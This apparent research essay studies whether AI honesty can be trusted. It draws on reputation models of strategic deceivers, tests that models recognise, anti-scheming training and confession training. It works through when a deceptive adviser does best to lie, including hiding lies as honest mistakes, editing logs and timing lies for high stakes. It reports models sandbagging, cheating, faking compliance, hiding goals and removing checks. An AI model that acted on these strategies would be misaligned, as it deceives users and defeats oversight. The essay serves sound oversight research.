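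In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021), human senders gave a series of messages to human receivers, with one key period counting for more than the others. Roughly a quarter of the time, malevolent senders told the truth until the key period and then lied. This tactic earned more on average than the other strategies observed. Most receivers were not cautious in the key period if the sender had not lied before. The results did not fit the standard equilibrium, in which everyone reasons correctly about everyone else. A model in which three quarters of the participants reason only in broad categories fitted better. Such receivers might notice that a sender usually tells the truth but overlook that the key period is different.

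### Honest mistakes as cover

The simple case assumes that one false report ends the relationship, which is too harsh if the adviser could have made an honest mistake. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to financial insiders and commentators whose information is imperfect. When a forecast fails, investors cannot tell whether the forecaster lied or made a mistake, so a dishonest forecaster can manipulate prices repeatedly without investors ever being sure of it.

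Suppose an honest adviser answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong 10% of the time. A dishonest one has equally good information but reverses its answer in one case out of ten, so it is wrong 18% of the time. A listener who initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the adviser is dishonest should raise that to about 17% after one wrong answer. Few people would dismiss an otherwise useful adviser on that evidence.

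Lies that can pass for honest mistakes have more of what Axelrod and Iliev call Stealth, which lowers the threshold for lying. A deceiver would then lie more often and over smaller matters, but each lie would be weaker evidence of dishonesty. Language models make many honest mistakes, especially on hard questions, so their lies would often be hard to tell from errors. Lies would be easier to spot in more accurate models, even if those models were no more honest.

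A deceiver with this kind of cover can exploit its reputation gradually, so people who watch only for one large betrayal could miss a steady series of small ones. In *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2018), every type of seller is tempted to cheat, and in the equilibria that are best for the seller, sellers build and exploit their reputations gradually. *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) examines an institution that makes regular public announcements and finds that the institution's behavior depends on which of three ranges its reputation is in.

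The problem is worse if the adviser can alter the record. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) models an honest player that never erases anything and an opportunist that can erase its bad actions at little loss to itself. A long enough good record is still valuable, but a player with a long lifespan does little better than the worst outcome the others could force on it. An AI agent that can edit its own logs presents a similar problem, since its overseers may not know whether a clean log is the original.

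### When keeping one's word earns no trust

So far the friend has simply told the truth. In *A Reputation for Honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020) ask what happens if an honest party also chooses strategically what to say. In their main example, a firm privately learns its production cost, announces whether it will deliver high or low quality, and then delivers one or the other. Later customers know whether the firm kept its word, but not what it promised. An honest firm can make whichever promise suits it but always keeps it, while an opportunistic firm can break its promise.

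An honest firm can fail even though it never breaks a promise. If customers believe that promises of high quality come mainly from opportunists, they won't buy from a firm that makes one. The honest firm then does better to promise low quality and deliver it, and so does the opportunist. Neither firm earns anything, and customers never learn which one is honest.

A little uncertainty about what the firm can do solves this problem. Suppose that on occasional days the firm can deliver only high quality, for instance because an inspector is present. An honest firm has to promise high quality on those days, so the promise is no longer such a strong sign of an opportunist. If customers doubt the promise and the firm keeps it, they become more confident that the firm is honest. This can happen only a limited number of times before they believe the promise. The result guarantees a very patient firm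 a payoff of at least 0.46, compared with an ideal of 0.5, if there is an even chance of low costs, a 1% chance that only high quality is possible and a 1% chance that only low quality is.

These promises concern future conduct, but Fudenberg and colleagues extend the result to a seller who puts in some effort, sees how the product turned out and then announces its quality. This is closer to an AI reporting on its finished work. A deceiver would also say that nothing is wrong, so people may discount that assurance even from an honest AI. To be believed, an honest AI might then claim doubts it didn't have. People trust assurances more if they have doubted them in cases that matter and then found them correct.

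The published version, by Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), explains why the doubt is necessary. When customers do not act on a promise, they must think it quite likely that the firm is an opportunist about to break its word, so a kept promise surprises them and changes their minds. They learn much less from a promise that even an opportunist would have kept. The paper also gives an example in which letting customers see the full history of promises and actions leaves the firm worse off in one equilibrium, so a more detailed record does not guarantee more trust.

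### What the listener can do

Suppose the listener caps the stakes of any one report and makes larger decisions in some other way. In the simplified case with d = 0.99, a cap of 0.5 lowers the stakes at which the enemy starts lying from 0.87 to about 0.43. The enemy still lies in 13% of its reports but gains only about half as much from each lie. It also now lies at stakes where it would previously have told the truth, so a clean record at those stakes, once uninformative, becomes some evidence that the sender is not an enemy.

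A cap could make the enemy honest if it gains from staying in service. If each further report is worth 1 to an adviser with d = 0.99, a lifetime of honest service is worth 100, so a lie that gains less than 100 is not worth losing its position. Salonen and Wiberg make a similar point about pay, noting that an attractive enough post could keep an able person with revolutionary views quiet for a very long time. Axelrod applies the idea to treaties. If the parties withdraw troops or give up weapons in stages of roughly equal importance, there need never be a moment when a party gains by breaking the treaty. Where honest service brings no such benefit, equal stakes lead the deceiver to strike immediately. In both cases the listener gives up the adviser's help with the largest decisions, where it may have been most useful.

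A listener can test a deceiver by raising the stakes gradually, as employers do with new employees, but if the deceiver knows the schedule, this works only when the stakes rise slowly. The deceiver compares a lie now with a larger one at the next report, and waits if the next stake multiplied by d is greater than the present one. With d = 0.99, it waits whenever the stakes grow by more than about 1% per report. If they grow more slowly, its best moment to lie is at the beginning, when it can do the least harm. At that pace, raising the stakes from 1 to 100 takes about 460 reports. The listener can go faster if the deceiver loses something by telling the truth. If it loses a tenth of what a lie would gain, the stakes can grow by 11% per report and reach 100 in about 44 reports. If they grow any faster, the deceiver has a reason to tell the truth until they stop rising.

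Hiding which cases matter is more effective in theory. An adviser that cannot see the stakes has no reason to wait for high ones. In the simplified case with d = 0.99, it would lie in its first report and gain 0.5 on average, compared with the 0.88 it could expect if it saw the stakes. The difference is far greater when critical cases are rare. In the example where one report in a thousand offers a gain of 1,000, with d = 0.999, a deceiver that recognises those cases can expect to gain about 500, while one that can't would lie at once and gain about 1.5 on average. In practice, the stakes can be hard to hide. An AI cannot repair a power station's software without reading it, and it may learn from the code what the software controls. Listeners could also audit some reports and penalise the lies they find, which would make lying less worthwhile without requiring them to hide the stakes.

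A shorter relationship makes a deceiver less patient, and a known end makes it willing to lie at lower stakes as the last report approaches. If an adviser will make exactly five reports and doesn't discount the future, it lies when the stakes exceed a threshold that starts at 0.74 and falls to 0.70, 0.63 and 0.50 over the next three reports. In the fifth report it lies whatever the stakes. *Le Bureau des Légendes*, a model of double agents over a fixed period, likewise finds that the arrangement breaks down towards the end. The approaching end gives an adviser less reason to lie if it doesn't know which report will be its last.

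Who replaces the adviser also matters. An enemy with five reports to make can expect to gain about 0.78 from its one lie, less than the 0.96 that an adviser with d = 0.999 can expect from an open-ended relationship. But a listener who keeps hiring enemies for five reports each will suffer at least one lie in every five reports, instead of about one in 23. Short appointments help if each new adviser is more likely to be a friend, but restarting the same AI model every morning only brings back the same adviser.

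### How well do the models fit AI systems?

Many AI systems start each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, but they could still manage a reputation because the threshold rule needs very little memory. In the open-ended case, c is the same for every report, so the adviser only has to judge the present stakes, assume that people still trust it, and tell the truth when the stakes are below the threshold. It does need a reason to care about later conversations. If a model cares only about the present one, d is zero, and it lies whenever it has anything to gain. Such a model would cause more small harms, but people would probably discover its dishonesty early.

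One model can also run as thousands of copies that share a reputation. Suppose the copies together make 10,000 reports a day and pursue a common goal that loses 1% of its value with each day's delay. The discount between one report and the next is tiny, so c rises to about 0.999. But with so many reports, one of the copies would probably meet a case above that threshold within hours. The copies would be more selective than a single adviser but would still find an opportunity sooner.

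Shared reputation helps the listener because one user who discovers a lie can warn all the others. But the reputation models above assume that the listener checks one report before relying on the next. Many copies could lie at once, before anyone had discovered the first lie. They could do this without communicating if they all followed the same rule and met similar cases. Capping how much depends on each report would then do little to limit the total damage, and developers would need to cap how much depends on all the copies together.

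The largest difference is that a model may never have chosen to build a reputation for honesty. As the previous section explained, training can remove the lies that graders notice and leave the others, with no calculation by the model. Whether the cause is strategy or training, if a model would tell the truth in all the easy cases, its truthful answers there cannot distinguish it from an honest model.

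The remedies do depend on why a model lies. A calculating deceiver responds to a cap on the stakes by lying over smaller things, where people can catch it with less harm done. A model that lies out of habit in a certain kind of case does not start lying elsewhere because of a cap, so the cap still limits the damage but no longer helps expose the lies. Raising the stakes slowly would not lead such a model to reveal itself early either. The deceptive choices that Yuan and colleagues found were also unstable and look little like a fixed threshold. The reputation models may therefore describe a danger from more strategic systems better than they describe the behaviour researchers have measured so far.

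Sobel's adviser also remains a friend or an enemy throughout, while developers can retrain a model between reports. After retraining, a good record may belong to a version that no longer exists. Retraining could also remove the goal behind a lie, so a sufficiently strategic model might wait to lie until being caught afterwards would no longer matter.

Unlike Sobel's listener, developers can also stage a case in which a lie appears to offer a large gain but nothing real depends on the answer. If the model does not recognise the test, a truthful answer could provide the evidence that low-stakes reports can't.

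## Does honesty in tests carry over to real use?

Developers can learn about a model's honesty from a staged test only if the model would behave the same way in real use. It may behave differently if the test differs in kind from the cases it later handles. It may also recognise a realistic test as a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Developers can reduce the first problem by testing a wider range of cases, but this does not help with the second if the model recognises the additional tests too.

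### Unfamiliar kinds of lie

Suppose a model is honest in 99% of its answers about general facts and in 60% of its reports on its own unfinished work. If 95% of test questions concern facts and the rest concern unfinished work, the model is honest in about 97% of its test answers. If real use is split evenly between the two, that falls to 79.5%. Testers can correct for the different mix if they know both rates, but if they never asked about unfinished work, they can do so only if honesty about facts predicts honesty about work.

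Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested for this kind of carry-over in lie detection. They put models that anyone can download into 12 settings that encourage lying. In one, a model plays a publicist and denies a client's criminal conviction. In another, it plays chess badly because the prompt threatens to delete it if it plays too well. In a third, it picks a wrong answer because a star marks that answer as correct, then justifies its choice without mentioning the star. The researchers collected about 200,000 labelled answers from eight model families. They trained models from Google's Gemma 3 family to judge, from a transcript of their own answers, whether they had lied, in effect training them to make accurate admissions. They trained on half the types of lie and tested on the other half.

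The measure of the detector's accuracy is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that it gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score for lying than a randomly chosen truthful answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie it covered, but the AUROC on new types stayed between 0.70 and 0.75. A tester who had tried only the familiar types would expect the detector to rank 5% of pairs wrongly, but on new types it would rank 25% to 30% wrongly.

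Neither longer training nor more varied examples closed the gap. Transfer seemed to depend on how similar two settings looked. Training on one kind of false claim of inability helped the detector spot deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with no special training when the researchers asked it about the lies. The failure therefore seems specific to narrow training on a smaller model, and lie detection in general may do better.

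These scores measure a model's ability to recognise lies, not its willingness to tell them. The rate of lying also varied by setting. Every model lied more than 76% of the time in the settings that encouraged deliberate underperformance, and less than about 32% of the time in those that tested sycophancy. Within a model family, the setting affected the rate of lying more than the model's size did.

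Some of the labels are doubtful. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with full information about each case, it changed about a quarter of them. The publicist may be playing a character, as in MASK. The model that followed the star may not know it did so, in which case no training could teach it to admit it. Part of the detector's failure may therefore come from grouping behaviours that have little in common. Hopkins and colleagues also did not test strategic deception in real use, where they expect detectors to do worse.

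In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, a workshop paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding ranked six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, by how often each manipulated others in bargaining, debate, a village scenario, sales and a committee. They counted withholding information as manipulation, as well as distorting it. If some models were generally more manipulative than others, the rankings would be similar across environments. But the rank correlation, which runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones, averaged only 0.055 across the ten pairs of environments and was negative in four of them. For example, the model that manipulated most in debate manipulated least in sales.

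With only six models, a correlation has to reach nearly 0.9 before it is unlikely to be due to chance, so none of the ten correlations means much alone. Still, a strong general tendency would have made most of them well above zero. The rankings also come from runs in which the instructions permitted manipulation, and the models might rank differently without that permission.

The researchers had more success predicting which circumstances would matter. In bargaining and the village, the models responded most to their instructions and rewards. In debate, sales and the committee, they responded most to how much manipulation would help them succeed. For a sixth environment, sorting an inbox, Zaman and colleagues predicted in advance that instructions would matter more than how hard it was to succeed honestly, and instructions mattered about six times as much. A developer might therefore learn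 from one environment which circumstances to worry about in a similar one, but not which model to trust. Instructions could have a very large effect. In the bargaining game, none of the six models lied when the prompt forbade manipulation, but under neutral instructions their rates of lying ranged from 1% to 47%.

### Training against covert behaviour

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a study with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers wanted to reduce scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing its own. They trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a set of principles against scheming before acting. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, which means deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant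 to the task. Across varied tests, the training cut the rate from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

Rare but serious failures remained. The trained o3 would still act covertly in about four of every 1,000 tasks like those in the tests, and the average does not show how much would be at stake in those four. OpenAI also warns that the models may have become better at recognising evaluations, which could explain some of the improvement.

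Suppose o3 never acts covertly when it suspects a test. For better recognition alone to explain its improvement, the share of tests it fails to recognise would have to fall by about 97%. That is possible, but a smaller fall would mean that better behaviour explained much of the improvement.

It is harder to say how often the model would act covertly in real use. Suppose a model recognises a share t of its tests as tests, and acts covertly in a share r of all its tests. It then acts covertly in at most r / (1 − t) of the tests it doesn't recognise, which are the best available guide to real use. If o3 recognised 80% of its tests, its overall rate of 0.4% could mean a rate of up to 2% when it thought the situation was real. If it recognised 99%, the limit would be 40%, which is too high to be reassuring.

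### How often models recognise tests

Models have become much better at recognising tests. In September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called out its evaluators or refused to answer about 13% of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic recorded significantly more spoken awareness of tests than in prior models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released that November, both voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

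A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for this in the internal signals of Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading those signals reviewed each transcript from an automated audit. A judge then scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, and found that it had in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The earlier 13% counted only open remarks and refusals, so the 43% does not represent a threefold rise.

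Other developers' models show the same trend. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, records more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

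Researchers can study the internal signals of open models more freely. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six of them with a linear probe, a simple activation probe. In each model, the probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, found that such signals persisted after the researchers rewrote the prompts, which makes it less likely that probes only pick up incidental differences in wording.

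In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company says this would make behavioural tests weaker evidence of good behaviour. It would also make the limit calculated above unreliable, because t includes the tests that a model recognises without saying so.

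### What recognition changes

Recognition distorts a result only if it affects behaviour. Suppose a model believes it is in a test in a share t of test cases and a share u of real ones. It is honest in a share a of cases when it believes this and a share b when it doesn't. If the cases are otherwise alike, honesty in tests exceeds honesty in real use by

(t − u) × (a − b)

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 80% of tests (t) and 10% of real cases (u), and is honest 99% of the time when it suspects a test (a) and 90% of the time when it doesn't (b). It is then honest in 97.2% of tests and 90.9% of real cases, a gap of 6.3 percentage points. The gap disappears if the model suspects a test equally often in both settings, or if it is equally honest whether or not it suspects one. The gap becomes negative if the model is less honest when it suspects a test.

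Researchers can measure a − b by changing what the model believes while keeping the task the same. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal signals linked to fake or suspicious material. The model then remarked on tests much less and in some cases misbehaved more, but it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. As Transformer reports, Anthropic concluded that recognising tests accounted for part of the model's improvement, and could not rule out that this recognition had lowered the measured rate of deception. The company suspected that a model keeps its ethical principles more in mind when it notices a test. That would be less sinister than trying to fool the evaluator, but users would still get a model that keeps those principles less in mind.

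An easier method is to tell the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line saying so at the start of a task that offered a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% without the line to 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days. The line was also chosen because it seemed the most revealing of several tried earlier.

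Cheating and lying are different, and Fable 5.2 did both. The numbers it claimed to use in its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, but by enough to matter. The author at first believed the model and suspected that the graders were wrong. Across a broader set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, yet it seemed to lie and overclaim about as much as Opus 5.5 did. Judging its honesty by its lower cheating rate would have been too optimistic.

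In another study, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI found that all six models they examined respected warnings less often in a safety test than in comparable work with Codex, the company's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones, so t was far above u, but a appears to have been lower than b.

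What the models thought the test was for may explain the result. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it measured respect for warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions planted in their material. A model that expects planted instructions may well mistake a genuine warning for one. The findings don't show that models are more honest in real use, because the researchers matched tests to real cases only approximately and measured obedience to warnings rather than honesty. They do show that developers can't assume that recognizing a test always improves a model's results.

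Recognising a test may also have little effect on a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test, and by Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. A high rate of recognition is therefore a reason to measure its effect. On cheema's reading, the Mythos 5.2 system card gives almost no indication of the direction or size of that effect.

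### Useless answers to harmful requests

A model's dishonesty can also make it look more dangerous than it is. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) gave harmful requests to more than 80 models. A model could refuse, comply, or pretend to comply by giving an answer that sounded harmful but was deliberately useless. Many models tended to pretend. In Google's Gemini family, newer and larger models did so more often, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never did.

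In a separate experiment, the researchers instructed models to write such answers and scored them with eight automated judges, programs that evaluators use to decide whether an attack on a model's safeguards has succeeded. The fakes fooled all eight, including two designed to check whether an answer was accurate as well as compliant. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes. A safety benchmark could therefore count an attack as successful when the attacker had received nothing usable. However, linear probes on the models' internal signals reliably identified the dishonest answers.

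The same trick would distort a test of dangerous abilities in the opposite direction. If a model deliberately gives poor answers to questions about weapons, an evaluator may conclude that it knows too little to be dangerous, and so underestimate what it could do for a user who managed to get its real answers. According to Kumari, Anthropic's risk report warns that a misaligned model could underperform on purpose to improve its chances of release or to face less monitoring.

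In the choice experiment, the researchers told models they could pretend, so the results do not show how often models think of it unprompted. Panfilov and colleagues also found no relationship between how often models chose to pretend and how often they lied on MASK. The manipulation study likewise found that dishonesty in one setting did not predict dishonesty in another.

### Dishonesty that tests have caught

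Tests do catch dishonesty, sometimes with large consequences. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests, and in some of them had not accurately disclosed what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short in staying within its authorisation and in reporting its work to users.

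The tests revealed the fault but not its cause. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause, keep the same base model for later versions and reward correct behaviour in further training. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, even though tests had again found a weakness in how the models reported on themselves. The system card that thezvi quotes says that both performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.2 Astra's similar scores on the other tests are hard to interpret because it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

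Developers also search more actively for problems. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, describes auditing agents, which are AI systems that repeatedly vary a task to try to make another model misbehave. The agents found models that removed checks blocking their progress, used other people's credentials, and made up replacement records without telling the user. A fixed set of tests may never include the conditions that produce such behaviour, but developers can add a failure to the set once auditors have found and confirmed it.

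### What a passed test is worth

Failing a test and passing it are not equally informative. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model would seriously deceive them in real use. A model that wouldn't still has a 5% chance of failing their test, for example through honest confusion. How much they learn from the test depends on how likely a deceptive model is to fail it.

| Chance that a deceptive model fails the test | Chance of deception after a pass | Chance of deception after a failure |
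|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.5% | 57% |
| 20% | 8.6% | 31% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |

If a deceptive model recognises most tests and behaves well in them, the second or third row applies. In the second row, a pass barely changes the developers' estimate, while a failure still triples it. A failure is weaker evidence if sound models also fail more often because they misread the purpose of a test, as the OpenAI models may have done with warnings. Developers would then have to examine the failed cases before judging the model.

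A good result does show, more narrowly, that this version of the model was honest in these kinds of cases, given how it interpreted the situation. Tests can also show whether a known fault has worsened since the last version, though a change in whether the model recognises the test can look like a change in its behaviour. They may also help rank models. In the study of warnings, OpenAI found that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, even though the test underestimated them all. Zaman and colleagues' results suggest that such a ranking may hold only for closely related tasks.

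A good test result does not establish how often the model will lie in real use, or that it would be honest in a kind of case nobody tested. It provides the least evidence about critical cases, which are rare and hard to stage convincingly. A claim about rare failures would also need many tests. If a model recognises nearly every test of a certain kind, the result may not support even the narrower conclusions. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

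Developers can make a test result more useful by running two matched versions, one with signs that it is a test and one without, and reporting the difference. They can also remove personal details from real conversations and have a model continue them. For tasks with tools, OpenAI uses another language model to simulate the tools' responses, but inconsistencies in the simulation can still reveal that it is a test. Monitoring real work avoids that problem, but rare failures may take a long time to appear, and the monitors miss some of them.

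Apollo Research has begun an assessment of OpenAI's models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that it will examine whether training gave the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether the models have attempted it during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Favourable findings on all four would be much stronger evidence than a good test score, provided they did not share a weakness. For example, a model that recognised tests and kept its plans out of its written reasoning could undermine two of the findings at once.

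## Can honesty hold in one channel if it fails elsewhere?

An honest-only channel would let people ask what had really happened, even if the rest of a model's output still flattered or misled them. It is useful only if it stays honest when the main answer does not.

### How a confession earns its reward

OpenAI tried to build such a channel by training a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model to write "confessions" about its answers. After the model answers the user, the developer sends a message requesting a confession. The confession lists the instructions and goals the answer should have met, including unstated ones, judges whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult decisions. Another model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, and this score affects the reward for the confession but not for the answer.

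The judge model that scores confessions can make mistakes, just like the one that scores answers. Barak and colleagues still expect training to reward honest confessions. On a hard programming problem, an honest attempt might have a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick a 50% chance, so training will favour the trick. If a false denial in the confession would also fool the judge half the time, an admission earns more as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. This should be easy, because the model can point to the lines where it cheated. The judge then only has to verify one specific claim, whereas to catch a false denial it would have to search the whole answer for faults.

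The advantage of honesty shrinks as flaws become harder to find. If the judge accepts 95% of true admissions and 50% of false denials, honesty has an advantage of 45 percentage points. If the flaw is so subtle that the judge accepts 94% of false denials, the advantage falls to one point, and training favours honesty only weakly.

OpenAI tested the basic argument with a judge that the model could fool. The model had to write texts whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge, a weaker model that was bad at counting, scored both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to write a number such as "(12)" after a sentence whatever its real length, and the judge accepted more and more wrong answers. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end of training the model confessed to nearly every failure to follow the word counts.

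Developers can train confessions without knowing whether the main answer was at fault. Barak and colleagues therefore want to include confessions in all of a model's ordinary training tasks, so that the model does not learn to confess only in situations that look like safety tests. This would address part of the evaluation awareness problem described above.

### What the 4.4% figure measures

OpenAI tried the trained model on tasks designed to provoke misconduct, such as cheating, scheming and making things up. Averaged across these tests, the rate of "false negatives" was 4.4%. OpenAI defines a false negative as a case in which the model disobeys its instructions and then does not confess. The figure is therefore the chance of both happening together, as a share of all answers. It is not the miss rate, which counts only the cases in which something went wrong:

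miss rate = 4.4% ÷ share of answers with a fault

OpenAI's headline figure of 4.4% is the share of all cases in which the model misbehaved and didn't confess. The miss rate, the share of faults it failed to confess, would be 8.8% if the model misbehaved in half of its answers and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth. A model that broke its instructions in 4.4% of cases and never admitted it would have the same score. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give an average for either the misconduct or the miss rate, so readers can't tell from the headline figure alone how far to trust a confession that reports no faults. In the word-count experiment, the miss rate fell almost to zero, but those faults were easy to verify.

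In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved round of training. When the model had done nothing wrong, training made little difference. When it had misbehaved, the trained version more often said the behaviour had caused it to fail an objective, and less often said it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred.

Results seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model was told that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. This gave it a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. In most of the apparent failures to confess, the model admitted that its answers were wrong but did not say it had been trying to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues consider these cases borderline, but for an overseer, the missing motive would be the most important part of the confession.

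The researchers also gave confessions to automated monitors that look for particular behaviours. In many cases a monitor did worse with the confession than with the model's written reasoning, and in some it did better. They note that the tests were a poor match for confessions, because many measured whether a hint had influenced an answer. Confessions also worked when the model wrote no reasoning, so they might remain useful if future models' reasoning became unreadable.

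### More honest, or only more thorough?

Sam Marks, who worked on the study by Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, doubts that confession training made OpenAI's model more honest. The training tasks gave the model no particular reason to lie in its report, and it confessed fairly well before training. OpenAI's researchers had found no deliberate omissions in the trained model's mistaken confessions. Marks wanted to see the same analysis for the untrained model, and it found no deliberate omissions either, so the training may have had little dishonesty to correct. His best guess is that the model simply became more thorough.

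Marks had at first suspected that the model was only learning what the judge that scored its confessions rewarded. Gabriel Wu, one of the confession researchers, replied that the tests used unfamiliar tasks and a different judge, which checked whether the confession described the specific misconduct. Marks dropped the suspicion. Wu did concede that the training judge seemed to score long confessions higher, and that a long confession contains more sentences that another judge might count as an admission. In that case the model would also make more false confessions, and on some tests it made slightly more.

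Wu and Marks also disagreed about the word-count experiment. Wu thought it showed a real gain, because the model had learned to cheat without anyone teaching it to, and its confessions still improved. Based on unpublished experiments in a similar setting, Marks expected that the confessions would have held up, and perhaps improved, without any confession training. Wu and his colleague Boaz Barak expected that the training had made the difference, but OpenAI had not compared results with and without it.

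A small independent reproduction with Qwen3-8B, an open model, gives Marks some support. Confessions about word counts again became more truthful with training. But models with no confession training also stopped making most of their false reports when the prompt told them to number every word before confessing, so many of those reports apparently came from not checking. The trained model's honesty was also fragile, since it admitted only about 3% of its failures when instructed to claim full compliance whatever the truth.

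Wu argues that trying harder to find the right answer comes close to honesty for most purposes. That seems right for everyday faults, since a user with broken code hardly cares whether a false assurance came from carelessness or deceit. It is less true of critical cases, because trying harder won't by itself make a model report a fault it has reason to hide. Marks suggests testing confession training in a setting where the untrained model lies in its confession. Barak is more interested in training confessions at a much larger scale to see whether the approach works.

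### Training a model to give itself away

Marks also argues that training a model to tell the truth improves its honesty only if it would otherwise have lied in the training examples. Much of the evidence for this comes from *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025). Li and colleagues wrote 385 school-level questions and used them to train GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. The model gave a false answer in half of these. In every conversation, the user then asked whether the answer had been true, and the model replied honestly. Li and colleagues call this self-report fine-tuning.

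The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a hidden goal. For example, while booking travel for a conference, it had to use only American Airlines, regardless of price. While planning a day trip, it had to share the user's location with an outside email address indefinitely. They instructed it to keep these goals strictly confidential. When they asked afterwards whether it had a hidden objective, the original model always denied it. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of runs without a hidden goal. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details from the trained model, depending on the task, and none from the original model.

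After the training, the model completed its hidden goals and evaded a monitor about as often as before, which is the pattern an honest-only channel is meant to produce.

Variations on the experiment suggest that it worked because the model learned to report what it believed, even when the belief was wrong. In one, the researchers supplied the false answers and trained the model only to admit they were false. The model then revealed no details of its hidden goals. In another, they used questions so hard that the model consistently believed a wrong answer. Training it to call that answer true, as it believed, preserved much of the benefit, while training it to call the answer false, which was accurate, removed most of it.

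Li and colleagues point out that the hidden goals in their experiment came from instructions, so the model could admit them just by disobeying an instruction to keep quiet. The training did make the model less obedient. It followed the developer's instructions over the user's conflicting ones 61% of the time, down from 72%. The researchers think this contributed to the result but was probably not the main cause. Goals that a model acquires during training may be harder to draw out, because the model may be unable to put them into words.

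### Giving honesty a separate voice

Wang and colleagues used similar examples, but three of their five settings involved models that had been trained to lie. In one training example, an assistant for drivers has instructions to play down serious faults. It tells someone with grinding brakes that the car is safe to drive, then admits when asked that this was dishonest and dangerous. Although none of the examples came from the five settings, training on them produced the rise in average honesty from 27% to 52%. Further training on unrelated material, such as computer code, raised honesty clearly less, so the models had not just forgotten how to lie.

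The researchers then tried to give the model an honest persona separate from the ordinary assistant. A marker in the user's question triggered the persona, and the model replied between matching tags. They used the honesty examples only in this mode. The persona still sometimes lied, and about the same things as the assistant. To separate the two more sharply, the researchers trained the assistant to lie in reply to the questions that the persona answered honestly. In another version, the persona wrote in an absurdly formal style, with warning signs drawn in punctuation. Neither method beat ordinary honesty training. The best result, 65%, came from training the assistant to be honest and then adding only the honest-mode prompt.

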